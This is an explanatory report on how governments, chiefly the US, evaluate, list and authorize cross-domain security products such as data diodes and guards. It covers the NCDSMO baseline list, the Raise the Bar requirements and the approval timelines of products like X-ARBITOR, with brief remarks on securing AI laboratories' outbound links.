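# Government certification and approval of cross-domain security products

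## What cross-domain products do and what approving one means

Cross-domain solutions (CDS) are controlled interfaces between computer networks of different sensitivity. They let people or machines read or move information across a boundary that would otherwise stay closed, and enforce rules about what may cross. Armed forces and intelligence services use them to connect classified networks to less classified ones, and operators of critical infrastructure use some of the same hardware. Because a faulty device can expose everything behind it, governments test the products and then list, certify or otherwise approve the ones that pass. Proposals to protect AI models from theft now call for related hardware on the outbound links of AI laboratories, which raises the question of whether any existing scheme could be used to approve it.

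### A weather file in, a report out

GCN (2014), a trade publication on government computing, describes an everyday case. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration compiles unclassified weather updates from 120 forecast offices. Air Force officers need the updates to plan missions, but they plan on higher-level networks that the weather staff aren't cleared to use, so the file has to be moved up to those networks. If, for example, the higher network is Secret and a planner there writes a short report that a civilian agency may read, the report has to be moved down to a lower-level network.

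The weather file may contain malicious code that damages the Secret network. The report may contain a Secret paragraph that its author forgot to remove or that somebody hid there. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) lists a threat that combines these dangers, in which an attacker sends malware up so that it can leak data through the path down.

Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing, compares a CDS with a firewall. A firewall usually connects networks at the same security level and blocks some of the traffic that would otherwise flow between them, whereas a CDS connects networks at different levels and allows limited traffic where there would otherwise be none. Most firewalls forward packets, the small units into which networks divide traffic, and filter them by protocol. A CDS forwards no packets.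 It filters content at the application layer (the message or document), allows only a few services, and can regrade data, which means changing its classification label.

A firewall can confirm that the right machine is sending the weather file to the right address as the right kind of traffic. It will not normally establish that the file is a well-formed forecast and nothing else, or that no paragraph of the report is Secret. The distinction is not sharp, since some firewalls handle traffic at the application level, as Adam's comparison allows, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a CDS as a kind of network gateway, built and tested to a much higher standard. Adam also contrasts how the two are tested. A firewall needs only commercial testing or an evaluation under the US programme for Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A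 CDS needs special government-run tests as well as an authorization process.

GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), a section of the security manual of New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, requires anyone who connects a Confidential, Secret or Top Secret network to any other network to use a CDS. It also forbids a direct flow from a Secret network to an unclassified one, so the planner's report would have to pass through a network of intermediate classification first.

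### Security domains and types of product

The networks in the example are security domains. A security domain is a network or system that runs under one security policy at one level of sensitivity. The official US definition, which Adam quotes, adds that a single authority administers it. The level depends on more than classification, so two Secret networks are separate domains if coalition partners may see the contents of only one. Adam's examples range from NIPRNet and SIPRNet, the US military's unclassified and Secret networks, to the data bus inside a vehicle. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also counts the internet as a domain, one with no defined policy and unbounded risk. When two domains are connected, engineers call the more trusted one the high side and the other the low side.

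US practice distinguishes three types of product. An access CDS lets one person work on several domains from one desk. Keystrokes and mouse movements go down to the low side, a picture of the screen comes back up, and no files move. This type has the most units in use, according to Adam. A transfer CDS moves data between domains, in one direction or both, and filters it on the way. The weather file and the report both need one. A multi-level CDS stores data of several classifications together, each item under its own label, and usually works with a transfer CDS that changes the labels. It is very hard to establish that a multi-level system is secure. In guidance last updated in 2021, the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote that Australia had no authorized multi-level systems.

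### How diodes, one-way gateways and guards work

A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction because it has no physical return path. It is usually an optical link with a light source on the sending side and only a light detector on the receiving side. A diode that points upwards lets the weather file into the Secret network, but an intruder cannot take data out through the same link, whatever software they control at either end. The diode controls only direction, so a virus can pass as easily as a forecast, and a diode that points downwards would release a whole archive as easily as one report. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers a diode insufficient for cross-domain security without further enforcement around it.

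Ordinary network software cannot use a bare diode. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries most file transfers, requires the receiver to acknowledge what arrives, and no acknowledgement can return across a diode. A one-way gateway therefore adds software on each side. On the sending side, a program stands in for the destination by accepting the file over TCP, sending the acknowledgements itself and ending the connection. It then sends the contents across the diode in a protocol that expects no reply, such as the User Datagram Protocol (UDP). On the receiving side, another program reassembles the file and opens a new connection to the real destination. Engineers call this a protocol break, and it also helps keep malformed network traffic away from the high side. However, the sender cannot tell from the link itself whether the file arrived intact. An attacker who took over the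 software could corrupt or withhold files but could not reverse the flow.

A guard inspects and filters data that cross between domains and blocks what the policy does not allow. For the planner's report, the guard checks that it comes from an authenticated user or system, ends the network connection, extracts the file and compares its structure with a description of the permitted formats. It may then take the file apart and rebuild it using only the elements the format calls for, which removes many hiding places. It reads the classification label, searches for forbidden words, and may hold the file until a person who knows the subject approves the release. A file that fails any step does not cross. Under the Australian guidance, a CDS should also monitor the size and volume of traffic and act when they exceed a set threshold. Under New Zealand's GCSB rules, designated people must authorize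 all data that leave a classified domain, and the agency must log every export.

Guards in service handle far more than weather messages. *Cross-domain Transfer* (Gwin and Barrett, 2016) describes the Information Support Server Environment, a guard that ran on 73 systems worldwide in September 2015. A US Air Force office manages the guard, which moves data both ways and, according to the paper, handles over 140 file types, including Office documents, images, video and chat.

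Such breadth weakens the assurance a guard can provide. A weather message in a fixed format has few fields, and a guard can check every one. People can hide data in a complex document in effectively unlimited ways, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre judges that a CDS handling such documents can only reduce the bandwidth of hidden channels. Human reviewers are also bad at spotting hidden content without technical help. Where traffic must flow both ways, a common design therefore gives each direction its own diode and filters, so that a weakness in one path does not compromise the other.

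### Evaluation, certification and authorization

GCN told agency buyers in 2014 that the US government had "reviewed and approved" the 35 products then on its baseline list, from which agencies choose. Vendors use "approved", "certified" and "accredited" just as freely. This usage conflates three acts that different people perform.

In an evaluation, a laboratory tests and analyzes a product. In certification, a scheme formally states what the laboratory found and confirms that it did its work properly. Authorization, called accreditation in older texts, is an official's decision to accept the risk of running a given product at a given site. Unlike evaluation and certification, which cover the product in general, authorization applies to one installation with its own networks, users and settings.

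The US Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), which Adam still lists as the governing policy in 2024, keeps these acts apart:

1. A certified laboratory assesses the technology, and the National Security Agency (NSA) conducts or oversees attempts to break it.
2. A product that passes can go on the baseline list, which the NSA's cross-domain office, the NCDSMO, now manages. Listing is the nearest US counterpart to a certificate.
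3. Assessors examine the installed system at its site, under an interim authorization.
4. The official responsible for that system decides whether it may operate.
5. A department-level body decides whether information may flow between the domains, since a leak at one base can harm everyone on the network.

The Information Security Risk Management Committee, or a working group called the DSAWG that acts for it, handles the last step. DoD Cyber Exchange, a Pentagon website, calls the DSAWG a "community jury" for evaluating risk. The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) allows units to request only listed products and requires them to get approval from both bodies before using one. An authorization therefore allows a particular operator to use a product for a particular purpose. In June 2025, DISA, the Pentagon's network agency, announced an authorization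 for Citadel, its own offering for transferring software.

Even if a guard has passed its laboratory assessment and is on the list, the DSAWG can still disapprove an air base's request to install it for the weather files. The base's low-side network may also be linked to a partner's network, where any leaked data would spread. The mission may not justify the risk. The DSAWG may also refuse, however good the guard is, because the base could use a shared, centrally run service instead. The US Department of Defense requires its units to use such a service wherever one meets the need.

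A product that is not on the list can still operate under a letter of exception if its owner submits a plan to move to a listed one. For an urgent mission, the chair of the DSAWG can grant an interim authorization, within 24 to 48 hours if necessary. An authorizing body weighs the need against the risk, and the laboratory's findings are one of the things it considers.

Suppose the base gets its authorization for a guard that admits weather messages in one format. Six months later, under pressure from users, an administrator allows Office attachments and has the guard check them only for forbidden words. The product is still on the list, but anyone on the high side can now send out secrets by hiding them in a picture. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists misconfiguration by authorized administrators as a common threat, and the belief that a CDS is "secure out of the box" as a common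 misconception. In the US military, a CDS found outside its approved configuration must be reported immediately to the chain of command for a decision on whether to disconnect it.

An authorization for one installation generally does not carry over to another. When mobile platforms or training systems need many copies of one installation, the DSAWG can authorize a fixed number together, but the copies must have the same mission, hardware, software, configuration, data types, filters, classification levels and risk environment.

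### Function and assurance

A list of filters describes what a guard is meant to do, and assurance is the grounds for confidence that the guard does it, even under attack. For example, two guards might run the same filters and block the same hundred test files but differ in design. In one, all the filters belong to a single program on a general-purpose operating system, and a flaw in the code that opens images would give an attacker control of the whole machine. In the other, each filter runs in its own compartment, a file must pass through all of them to reach the low side, a crash blocks traffic, and outside specialists have spent months reviewing the source code. A brochure could describe both guards identically, but an official protecting a Secret network has good reason to accept the compartmented guard and reject the other.

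High assurance is also easier to reach for a small product than for a large one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre thinks a complete CDS is unlikely to go through Australia's high-assurance evaluation programme, and encourages builders to use components that have, such as data diodes. Evaluators have essentially one property to establish for a diode. A guard that handles 140 file types needs code to interpret each of them, and any of that code may contain a mistake.

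Four kinds of evidence support assurance. In design analysis, reviewers study the architecture and the list of expected threats, looking for a route around the filters or a single part whose failure would open the boundary. They can do this before the product is built, but they cannot catch errors that programmers make later. In testing, a laboratory runs the product and checks that each control works as specified. This catches some of those errors, but it covers only the inputs the testers thought of, and an attacker will look for others.

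Penetration testing uses people who think like that attacker. In the US Department of Defense procedure, they search for vulnerabilities, examine the source code and try to subvert the protection mechanisms. A successful break-in is conclusive, but the value of a failed attempt depends on the testers' skill and how long they had. Proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked by computer, that a design or program has a stated property for every possible input. No amount of testing can show this. But a proof covers only the stated property and rests on assumptions, such as that the processor behaves as documented. Proofs also take so much labour that they have largely been confined to small components.

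### Questions for every scheme

Schemes that all speak of approval differ in how they answer five questions:

- **What is tested?** It may be a component such as a diode, a complete product, or an installed system with its settings.
- **Against which attacker?** The Australian guidance has foreign intelligence services in mind. A product that stops careless users may not stop them.
- **By whom?** The testers may work for the government, for an independent laboratory or for the developer.
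- **For how long does the result hold?** A US cross-domain authorization lasts at most three years, with a review every year, and a change to the product can require new tests.
- **Who may use it?** The U.S. Army directs its units to a copy of the baseline list on SIPRNet, a Secret network that most private companies cannot reach.

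## The US baseline list and the Raise the Bar requirements

The SIPRNet list to which the Army directs its units belongs to the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office (NCDSMO), part of the National Security Agency. The office also writes the security requirements for cross-domain products, called Raise the Bar, and oversees the laboratories that test products against them. The officials and committees described above, not the NCDSMO, authorize installations.

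### How the office came about

In March 1997 the US Department of Defense issued a policy memorandum on "Secret and Below Interoperability", the linking of Secret networks to lower ones. The department's 2015 cross-domain policy cancelled that memorandum and cites the founding documents of the NCDSMO's predecessors. In March 2007 the chief information officers of the department and of the intelligence agencies chartered a joint Unified Cross Domain Management Office. In December 2011 the officers issued a memorandum on using the office's baseline products. By March 2014 the office had become the Unified Cross Domain Services Management Office.

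According to Adam, the NCDSMO has operated since 2017. A joint memorandum from the two chief information officers formally established it on 15 February 2019, replacing the older office. The 2015 policy still uses the older office's name, which should now be read as the NCDSMO.

The U.S. Army wrote in its 2024 policy that the change was made because past cross-domain solutions were "deficient from a development, deployment and use perspective", but it gave no examples. A revised Raise the Bar strategy dates from November 2017.

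The office drew its authority from National Security Directive 42 of July 1990, which made the NSA's director the National Manager for national security systems. These are the government systems that carry classified information or that military and intelligence operations depend on. The White House's *Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense, and Intelligence Community Systems* (2022), known as NSM-8, named the NCDSMO and listed its tasks. The office was to advise the owners of these systems, run outreach programmes, develop standards and filtering requirements, and operate a single testing programme for the whole government.

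NSM-8 also dealt with products already in service. Agencies that ran a CDS connected to a national security system had to:

- confirm that they were archiving intact, machine-readable logs from the CDS and the systems around it, and give the National Manager access to them;
- confirm that they had installed the latest authorized patches;
- report how far they had got in upgrading to a version that complied with Raise the Bar;
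- submit a dated plan for bringing every installation up to the NCDSMO's requirements, and name any lack of funds that stood in the way;
- keep an inventory of all their cross-domain installations;
- report any break-in on a network that hosted a CDS, if either side of the CDS connected to a national security system.

The last duty covered an intrusion on the low side of a guard, even if nothing classified was stored there. The request to name funding barriers suggests that the White House expected some agencies to be running older products because they could not pay for new ones. The number of agencies that did so is not public, since the inventories could be classified up to Top Secret. An agency head could exempt a system from any part of NSM-8 for reasons such as military or intelligence need.

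### A new legal basis in June 2026

The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), or NSPM-12, rescinded both the 1990 directive and NSM-8 on 12 June 2026. The NSA's director remains National Manager, still advises agencies on cross-domain products and must still test products to establish which are approved. NSPM-12 does not name the NCDSMO.

NSPM-12 mainly changes who issues binding rules. Under NSM-8, the National Manager could issue binding operational directives after coordinating with the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. Under NSPM-12, the National Manager sets cross-domain requirements "through the CNSS", the Committee on National Security Systems. The NSA has one of the committee's four seats. The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office have the others, and a member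 of the National Security Council staff chairs it. The National Manager can still issue emergency directives alone. The mandate now also covers "alternative technical solutions" for separating security domains, in addition to cross-domain products.

NSPM-12 does not repeat NSM-8's list of reporting duties for cross-domain products. It gave the committee 90 days, until 10 September 2026, to decide which directives issued under NSM-8 to keep, and required the National Manager to rescind the rest. The committee's decision will determine whether agencies must still report their progress towards Raise the Bar. The review does not cover emergency directives. The Army's 2024 policy cites one from 2023 on reducing the risk of cross-domain products for internet-accessible networks.

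Testing and listing appear to have continued as before. In August 2026, NSA's web page *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* still cited the rescinded 1990 directive as part of the office's authority. The same month, *Everfox Unveils Updated High Speed Guard* (Edwards, 2026) reported the vendor's statement that its guard had completed the latest cycle of baseline testing. A commentator in GovCIO Media's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems* expected vendors to face "necessary friction" where the committee adds its own requirements, and gave cross-domain systems as one example.

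### What a place on the list means

Adam states that a CDS must be on the baseline to be deployed on the US military's classified networks. The letters of exception described earlier allow deployment of a CDS that is not on the baseline.

Under the US Department of Defense's 2015 policy, an entry on the list requires two statements. An assessor confirms that the product's requirements are correctly defined and that the product implements them correctly, based on tests run outside any live network against the office's own standards. The submitter confirms that somebody will support the product for the rest of its life. This statement must cover patches, configuration control, distribution control, help desks, training and a plan for parts that go out of production. If a government office manages the product, that office must state in writing that it has the money to support it. A product from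 a firm that may not last therefore has a poor chance of being listed, even if it tests well.

A product also needs a sponsor. A military service or defence agency that wants a new technology on the list is supposed to approach its cross-domain support element, the team through which it deals with the NCDSMO, before development starts. A certified laboratory then tests the product for a fee. The 2015 policy gives vendors some help in finding a sponsor, because it requires the NCDSMO to publish requests for information at least twice a year on needs that no listed product meets.

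A product can pass its laboratory assessment before it is listed. Owl Cyber Defense's *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision*, a vendor announcement, called a product "certified" when it had passed the assessment after months of testing but was still "awaiting listing".

Adam advises a programme that thinks it needs a CDS to ask first whether it could change its own system so that the need disappears. If it cannot, it should consider three courses in order:

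1. **Buy.** The programme takes a product from the list and gives it new rules or format descriptions. Adam considers this the fastest and cheapest course, with the least risk that approval will fail.
2. **Modify.** It pays the maker of an existing product to add a protocol, a data format or a smaller housing. A certified laboratory has to test the changes.
3. **Build.** It develops a new product only when neither of the other courses will do. Adam warns of a cost in the millions of dollars and two to five years of development.

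This order favours products that are already listed, and so does the policy on evidence. When a second agency installs a product, the department repeats only the tests that the new environment requires and accepts the earlier results for the rest. ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet, quoted an executive at Raytheon's cyber products business as saying that the next agency to use a product "in a similar manner" can draw on the existing test evidence and start sooner. He had products to sell, but the saving is real. His qualification matters because tests of a guard passing weather messages provide much less evidence about the same guard passing Office files.

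### Secret and below, Top Secret and below

Cross-domain connections in the US government fall into two ranges with different overseers. Secret and below interoperability (SABI) covers links among unclassified, Secret and coalition networks, while Top Secret and below interoperability (TSABI) covers links that reach Top Secret networks. Vendors advertise a listing for one range or both, and a SABI listing does not cover TSABI links.

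The U.S. Army's 2024 policy, for example, covers only SABI products, which the Army's cross-domain office takes through the Pentagon's approval boards. It excludes special access programmes and the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, the network for Top Secret intelligence. The Army's intelligence staff oversees cross-domain products for Top Secret intelligence. At department level, a CDS that connects to a Top Secret intelligence network must follow the policy of the Director of National Intelligence, and Adam warns that it may go through a different approval process.

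Adam relates the assurance a product needs to the distance between the domains it joins. A link between two Secret networks with different coalition partners needs relatively little, and a link from a Top Secret network to an unclassified one needs close to the most. The department's policy prohibits cascading, in which information flows down through more levels than a system is accredited for without an isolated device to enforce the rules at each transfer. The department also asks planners to consider chaining two different products, one between unclassified and Secret and another between Secret and Top Secret, so that a flaw in one would not open the whole route.

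### How many products, and how they leave

In 2014 the list had 35 products from 15 companies, according to ExecutiveGov. The NCDSMO's public web page gives no current figure, so outsiders learn of additions mainly from vendors. Early in 2026, Smith's *Everfox MESA Added to NCDSMO Baseline Product List for Cross-Domain Data Sharing* reported one such addition, MESA, which builds on an access CDS.

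Products leave through a second list. NIST's glossary entry *cross domain sunset list*, published by the US standards institute, defines it as the list of products that are no longer available for new installations and whose owners must replace them within a set time. The US Department of Defense gives four reasons for moving a product there:

- its components have reached the end of their life and no longer have support;
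- a newer version, or a significant change to its security configuration, has superseded it;
- it no longer meets a need;
- it has serious security problems, and the department's risk committee agrees that users must remove or replace it at once.

Only the last reason requires immediate action. In the other cases, the official responsible for the installation agrees a replacement period with the risk committee. An owner who wants to keep the product beyond its sunset date needs a letter of exception and should apply at least a year ahead where possible. The cross-domain office reports every quarter on the progress of owners' replacement plans. Moving a product to the sunset list because of its age also triggers a review of whether the user could switch to a shared, centrally run service.

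Treating old products separately from dangerous ones makes sense for military users, who cannot remove a guard in the middle of an operation. It also means that some installed products are no longer on the baseline list but are still in legitimate use.

### What Raise the Bar demands of a design

The NCDSMO describes Raise the Bar as a strategy for the design, development, assessment, implementation and use of cross-domain products. The requirements themselves appear in a set of documents on restricted government sites. Adam gives their titles and a line on each, which is the best official outline in public:

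| Document | Version | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CDS Design and Implementation Requirements | 4.1, 11 July 2022 | How to design, implement and deploy a CDS |
| Security Assessment of CDS: Process and Requirements | 4.1 | How laboratories and site assessors test one |
| CDS Development and Testing Environment Security Requirements | 1.1, 12 January 2022 | Isolation and security of the networks on which people develop, test and integrate a CDS |
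| Cyber One-Way Taps Technical Requirements | 1.0 | Design, implementation and testing of one-way taps and diodes |
| CDSE 101: Guidance and Requirements | 1.0 | Certification and duties of the support teams in each agency |

Outsiders depend largely on vendors for the content of the design requirements. Vendors usually summarize the filtering rules with the acronym RAIN, which stands for redundant, always invoked, independent implementations, and non-bypassable. The planner's report from the earlier example illustrates each requirement.

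Suppose the report contains a picture, and the guard has only one program that opens pictures and removes anything hidden in them. A bug in that program could let a crafted picture through. Redundancy means a second filter checks the picture again. If both filters use the same image library, the same bug lets the picture through both, so their implementations have to be independent, with different code and preferably different authors. "Always invoked" means every file goes through every filter that applies to its type, even if the sender is trusted. "Non-bypassable" means the machine has no other route from the high side to the low side, even for a program that an attacker has taken over.

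One-way transfer strengthens the last of these properties. In a typical design, data enter through a diode, pass through the filters and leave through another diode. An attacker on the internet who sends a malformed weather file may still take over the first filter. But that filter cannot send anything back through the entry diode, so the attacker cannot see what happened or adjust the next step in response.

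Owl Cyber Defense gives a similar account in *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*. It describes a focus on data flow and content filtering, which leads to more complex architectures, and calls hardware-enforced one-way transfer an essential component wherever one side is a less trusted network such as the internet. Owl makes diodes, so it profits from this interpretation. It also acknowledges the drawbacks: higher prices, effects on performance and operating procedures, and the departure of some vendors from the market. Fewer vendors would mean less choice for agencies required to buy from the list.

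The official outline supports part of the vendors' account, since the NCDSMO thought one-way devices important enough for their own document. Adam adds that building a CDS in hardware, for example on chips configured for one task, can greatly reduce the long-term cost of maintaining it in a weapon system. Products for the battlefield also need active protection against tampering and stray electronic emissions that an enemy could read.

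The NCDSMO sets rules for isolating the networks on which developers write and test code, because somebody who gets into the vendor's network can plant a weakness in the guard before it ships. No filter can stop this attack, and the laboratory may not find the weakness. Adam puts supply-chain threats first in his list of dangers to cross-domain products. The public summary does not specify how strict the isolation must be or who inspects the networks.

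Officials and vendors disagree on how binding Raise the Bar is. In the talk *Birds of a Feather*, Bachicha (2022), the engineer who leads cross-domain transfer at Sandia National Laboratories, called it a list of guidelines that the NCDSMO recommends. The U.S. Army tells its units that they must strictly adhere to it. Mercury Systems, a vendor, claims that only compliant products can be considered for national security use. That claim goes too far, at least for installed equipment, because NSM-8 called for agency plans to reach compliance in 2022, which implies that some of the agencies' products did not comply. For a new product, the Army's reading is the safer guide, since, according to Owl, the laboratory assessment covers compliance with the latest requirements.

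### Versions and deadlines

The U.S. Army dates the revised strategy to November 2017, and Eclypsium, a security vendor, dates the first release of Raise the Bar requirements to 2018. The dates are consistent if the strategy came first and the detailed requirements followed. According to Adam, the office updates the requirements every year to account for new threats, new technology and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

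Public documents do not show a new version every year. The newest one mentioned is 4.1, released in July 2022, which appears in the Army's April 2024 policy and the October 2024 edition of Adam's briefing. Either newer versions exist and officials had no occasion to cite them in public, or the yearly updates have slowed.

None of these documents sets a common deadline for removing older products. The Department of the Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025) extends Raise the Bar to commercial cloud services that move data between classification levels. It makes one Army agency the sole provider of such services, and units that use any other provider risk losing their authorization to operate, but it sets no deadline for replacing older equipment. The 2015 policy leaves the timing to agreements about each installation, and NSM-8 called for a dated plan from each agency.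 A general deadline may exist in a restricted directive.

### The control overlay

Raise the Bar works alongside a more general system of security controls. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls for government computers, covering subjects from passwords to physical locks. CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, adapts the catalogue to national security systems. An agency first judges how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, and the instruction specifies a starting set of controls for that level of harm. An overlay then adjusts the set for a particular kind of system by adding controls, removing others and specifying details that the catalogue leaves open.

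The overlay for cross-domain solutions is an attachment to CNSSI 1253, and the version that Adam lists dates from 8 February 2023. US Department of Defense policy directs the cross-domain office to supply standard assessment objectives and common test procedures for the overlay, so that different laboratories examine the same control in the same way. The office also maintains a risk model that the approving committees use. Site assessors apply the overlay too, so it covers the room, the network and the administrators around the product as well as the product itself.

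According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization*, the requirements on a product are based on the government's general risk management procedure, the overlay and Raise the Bar. A guard can therefore meet the Raise the Bar rules on filtering and still fall short of other requirements, such as those for recording administrators' changes.

The public NIST catalogue can be used to partly check what vendors report about Raise the Bar. Its fifth revision, from 2020, includes a control on enforcing information flow, AC-4, with many optional enhancements for transfers between security domains. One calls for redundant and independent filtering mechanisms for each type of data. Another arranges the filters in a linear pipeline enforced by access controls. A third uses hardware to enforce one-way flows, and a fourth prevents content that has failed a filter from reaching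 the receiving domain. These closely match the vendors' RAIN summary, so the broad principles of Raise the Bar are essentially public. The catalogue alone does not show which enhancements the overlay makes mandatory, or how a laboratory decides that two filters are independent enough.

### One-way taps and diodes

The Cyber One-Way Taps Technical Requirements cover much simpler hardware than a guard. A tap copies the traffic on a cable and sends the copy to another system, usually one that monitors for intrusions. If that system belongs to a more trusted network, the tap crosses a boundary between domains and must let nothing flow back, as a data diode must.

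This is the closest thing the United States has to a government standard for simple hardware on an outbound link. An evaluator can check the optics and the circuit board for a return path.

Adam's briefing gives the document's title, number and version, and a one-line summary. The summary does not specify which tests a laboratory uses to show that no return path exists, or whether those tests cover faults and deliberate tampering. It also does not indicate whether a device that passes gets its own entry on the baseline list, or whether an agency may place one between two domains without filters around it. Neither the title nor the summary mentions how fast data can leave. A diode that meets the requirements could still send data out as fast as its optics allow.

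Owl Cyber Defense said it would continue supplying hardware diodes to government customers while it brought its full cross-domain products into line with Raise the Bar. Owl evidently expected agencies to keep buying these simpler devices, though its plan does not show which installations the authorities would approve.

### Who may use the scheme

The NSA says Raise the Bar is intended to apply to all cross-domain products that protect classified US government information or are sold for export. Adam describes the exported group more narrowly, as products developed for the Foreign Military Sales programme, through which the US government sells arms to other governments. Even a listed product must satisfy the rules on disclosing military information and on exporting arms and technology before it can be sold abroad.

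Private firms take part in the scheme mainly as vendors, or as defence contractors whose networks connect to the department's. A bank or an AI laboratory protecting its own secrets on its own network is neither, so it would have no agency to sponsor a product, no access to the list and no approving committee to accept the risk on its behalf. It might buy a product that happens to be listed, but it could not readily find out what the listing established.

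### Requirements that outsiders cannot read

The obvious criticism of the scheme is its secrecy. The NSA's public page directs readers who want its standards to Intelink, the government's internal network service, at three levels of classification. Even the unclassified site requires a government smart card. A hospital, an allied company or an academic can learn that a product is "on the baseline", but not which version of the requirements it met, in which configuration, or what weaknesses the laboratory found and the government accepted. Outsiders also cannot tell whether products built to Raise the Bar leak less than their predecessors, because no public record of failures exists for either group.

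The case for keeping the material closed is serious. Adam calls cross-domain products a high-value target, and an attacker who knew which models guard Secret networks could buy one and take it apart. Any flaw they found might be exploitable at every site that uses that model. Test reports would help an attacker even more, since they describe weaknesses that remain in deployed products until the next upgrade. The office revises the requirements partly in response to vulnerabilities, so a reader could also compare two versions to work out what had gone wrong in products built to the older one.

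This reasoning is strongest for test reports and inventories of installed equipment. It is weaker for the general design requirements, because they are on an unclassified network, vendors and laboratories have to work from them, and NIST has already published much of their substance. A foreign intelligence service can probably get a document with that many readers, whereas an independent researcher who might notice a missing requirement cannot. Cryptography shows that a more open approach is possible in the same field. In NSM-8, the White House told agencies to use NSA-approved protocols based on public standards, and allowed special ones only where a mission required them. It gave interoperability as the reason, but open standards also let outside specialists look for mistakes.

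Outsiders have to rely largely on the vendor's word that a product is listed. For Everfox's MESA, the public evidence Smith cites is a LinkedIn post by the company.

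## How long US approval takes: X-ARBITOR and other products

Vendors' announcements are also the main public evidence of how long approval takes, but most report only that a product has passed. X-ARBITOR, a transfer guard that the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and the contractor Peraton built to meet Raise the Bar, is an exception. Peraton announced both the start of laboratory testing and the product's addition to the baseline list.

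### X-ARBITOR's 349 days

Peraton's *X-ARBITOR Cross Domain Solution Enters LBSA Testing Phase* (2020), a press release of 10 September, reported that the guard had begun its lab-based security assessment (LBSA), the US government's laboratory test of cross-domain products. Peraton and AFRL expected testing to end around January 2021 and the guard to be ready for installation that spring. Peraton (2021) announced on 25 August that X-ARBITOR had completed the assessment and was on the list for both Secret-and-below and Top-Secret-and-below links.

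The announcements are 349 days apart, about eleven and a half months. The second came roughly seven months after testing was expected to end, and two to five months after the guard was supposed to be available, depending on which part of spring Peraton meant. A listing only allows sites to choose a product, so the first site probably began using the guard even later.

Announcement dates only approximate test dates. The laboratory may have started testing before the first press release, and the listing may have preceded the second. The interval also includes any time between the last test and the listing. Neither the company nor the laboratory has publicly explained the delay.

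Peraton's forecast may have been too optimistic. It allowed about four months for testing, but Owl Cyber Defense, a competitor, says a laboratory assessment takes six to nine months. A nine-month assessment starting at the first announcement would have lasted until June 2021, leaving less than three months for listing. The guard could therefore have missed its dates without a serious failure.

X-ARBITOR also had advantages that most new products lack. AFRL had supported its predecessor, the Information Support Server Environment, for over 25 years. *X-ARBITOR*, AFRL's notice of the listing, says that the NSA's requirements include the guard's design among a limited number of acceptable patterns. A firm with a new design and no government partner would probably wait longer.

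### What each test covers

Adam lists eight kinds of test for cross-domain products and describes four of them:

| Test | When it applies | What evaluators test |
|---|---|---|
| Full LBSA | A new product, or a revision too large for a delta test | Every feature, whether or not the customer plans to use it, with most attention to new or changed functions |
| Delta LBSA | A new version of a product that has already had a test | Everything the vendor has changed since that test |
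| Regression LBSA | The vendor has fixed problems from a full or delta test | The fixes |
| Site-based security assessment | Installation at a site, or preparation at a depot or staging site | The product as configured for use |

In a laboratory assessment, evaluators run functional tests, try to break in, and check the product against written requirements. To test the functions of the earlier weather guard, they might send a valid forecast and then one with an extra field, and confirm that only the first arrives. A penetration tester would look for a malformed file that crashes a filter, or for a route around it. According to Owl Cyber Defense, penetration testing follows standards from the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The requirement checks compare the design with Raise the Bar and the control overlay. An evaluator might check whether two supposedly independent image filters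 share a library.

A full test must cover every feature, which helps explain why the assessment takes months. Peraton advertised that X-ARBITOR supported more than a hundred file types. A first customer who needed only two would still have had to wait for tests of the rest.

The laboratory also produces a technical risk rating. The approving boards consider this rating along with the sensitivity of the data and the risk from the partner at the other end of the link, so they may accept a guard on one link and reject the same guard on another.

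Adam names modular pipeline component testing, ruleset testing, an extended site-based assessment, and testing by the developer, but does not describe them. Judging by their names, the first covers a single filter that plugs into a larger chain, and the second covers a new set of rules for what may cross. If so, a site that wanted its guard to accept one more message format might need only a ruleset test.

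In a site-based assessment, a team examines the product while it is connected to the systems it will serve. Laboratory evaluators test the device in isolation, so they cannot see whether an administrator at an air base has left a filter switched off or whether the guard's logs go to a server nobody monitors. The site team looks for such problems and confirms that the settings match the approved ones. For a guard inside an aircraft or a vehicle, the team can do this at a depot before installation.

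### Waiting for a laboratory

Adam outlines five stages of an assessment: a request for testing, scheduling and funding, planning, execution, and finalization. Much of the delay can build up before execution.

Design documentation is typically the longest step, according to Owl Cyber Defense. The vendor describes the product in detail and maps the design to each applicable requirement, and the documents may go through many rounds of revision. Meanwhile, the parties look for money to pay the laboratory, often from the agency or military service that sponsors the product. The vendor then submits the documents to the NCDSMO for a security design review.

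A successful review leads to a place at a certified laboratory, but the laboratory must have relevant experience and free capacity. Testing may also be delayed because the sponsor has approved the funding but not yet paid it, or because the device is unfinished. The evaluators must read the documents, write a test plan, visit the developer, install the device and receive training on it. Hands-on testing starts only after a final readiness review. Owl's figure of six to nine months covers only the assessment, so the time from a vendor's first design document to a listing is considerably longer.

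After running the tests, the evaluators brief the vendor on their findings. Each problem the vendor has to fix can lead to a regression test, and the product still has to be listed. Owl Cyber Defense called XD Vision, a voice and video hub, "certified" during this last stage, before it was listed.

### The four phases of a connection

Once a product is listed, a unit of the US Department of Defense still needs permission to connect it. Adam divides this process into four phases. DISA's *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide*, in its version of March 2023, gives the phases different names but provides much more detail:

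1. **Definition.** The unit explains what it needs to move and why. An officer of at least colonel's rank, or a civilian equivalent, signs a memorandum confirming the need. The unit's cross-domain support element then opens a request in a registry on SIPRNet.
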